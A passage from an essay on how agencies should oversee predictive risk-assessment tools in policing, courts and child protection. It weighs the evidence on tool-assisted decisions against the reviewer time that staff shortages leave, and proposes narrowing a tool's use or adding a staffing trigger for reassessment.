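The two proposals overlap on validation and monitoring, and differ mainly over what an agency should do while the evidence is missing. Kent and colleagues can point to good evidence that tools predict better than people working without them. Green replies that a person decides how to use an advisory tool's prediction, so the agency needs evidence about how the two perform together. The field trials support him on this point. In the Colorado child-protection trial, children did better when teams saw the score, while the Dane County trial found no significant improvement in judges' decisions,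 even though both tools might have passed a test of accuracy alone.

Green's default has a weakness too, because it doesn't test unaided judgement in the same way. Nobody had to prove that judges whose release rates range from 50% to 90% were deciding well. It would be fairer to compare officers with the tool, officers without it, and a simple checklist, without presuming that any of them is best.

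### An agency with no spare staff

If the four reviewers applied every safeguard in full, each day they would together spend 100 minutes recording first judgements, 114 giving reasons, 42 writing and reviewing planted cases and 30 rereading files. That is 286 minutes, almost a quarter of their time. With 200 cases a day, they would have about four and a half minutes left for each. Administration takes four of those minutes, so they would have 34 seconds to read each file, compared with about two minutes without the safeguards.

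The agency must therefore give something up, and what it should give up depends on whether the tool creates the work. A police force that scores everyone in its database chooses how many names to investigate. It can raise the cut-off until the list is short enough to review, and openly accept that it will miss more people. A child-protection hotline can't choose how many calls it receives, with or without a tool. Dropping the score there would save a little checking time, but staff would still have to judge the same 200 calls in six minutes each, without a summary of the family's history. Kent and colleagues' argument is strongest in that situation.

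Narrowing the tool's use is often better than dropping it. The agency could keep using the score to decide which files to open first, where even an average tool finds more than twice as many of the relevant people as chance. It could stop using the score to justify custody or strict supervision unless someone has had time for a full review. The order of the queue still affects people, so the agency would have to keep reading some files from the bottom. But the next person who opens a misplaced file can correct the mistake, which isn't possible once someone has spent a month in custody.

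There are stronger grounds for dropping a tool altogether if:

- nobody independent has tested it on the people the agency assesses, and the agency can't pay for a test;
- a pilot shows that hurried officers make worse decisions with the score than without it;
- a short checklist that costs almost nothing to maintain does as well; or
- the services that a high score used to lead to have gone, and only surveillance is left.

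Durham gave up HART because of the cost of maintaining it properly. That reason was defensible on either view, because an agency that can't afford to check an imperfect tool can't know whether it is better than nothing.

The Council on Criminal Justice tells agencies to budget for a tool's whole life, run a pilot that ends in a formal decision, and refuse a tool if they can't provide its safeguards. It also lists events that should trigger a full reassessment, including major updates, new uses and performance problems. A cut in staff is not on the list, although a pilot in which reviewers had 12 minutes per case is weak evidence of how well they would oversee the tool with six. An agency could add a staffing trigger to the original approval, while it still has the staff. For example, if reviewers averaged less than eight minutes of reading per file for a month, the score would stop counting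 towards custody decisions until they had enough time again.
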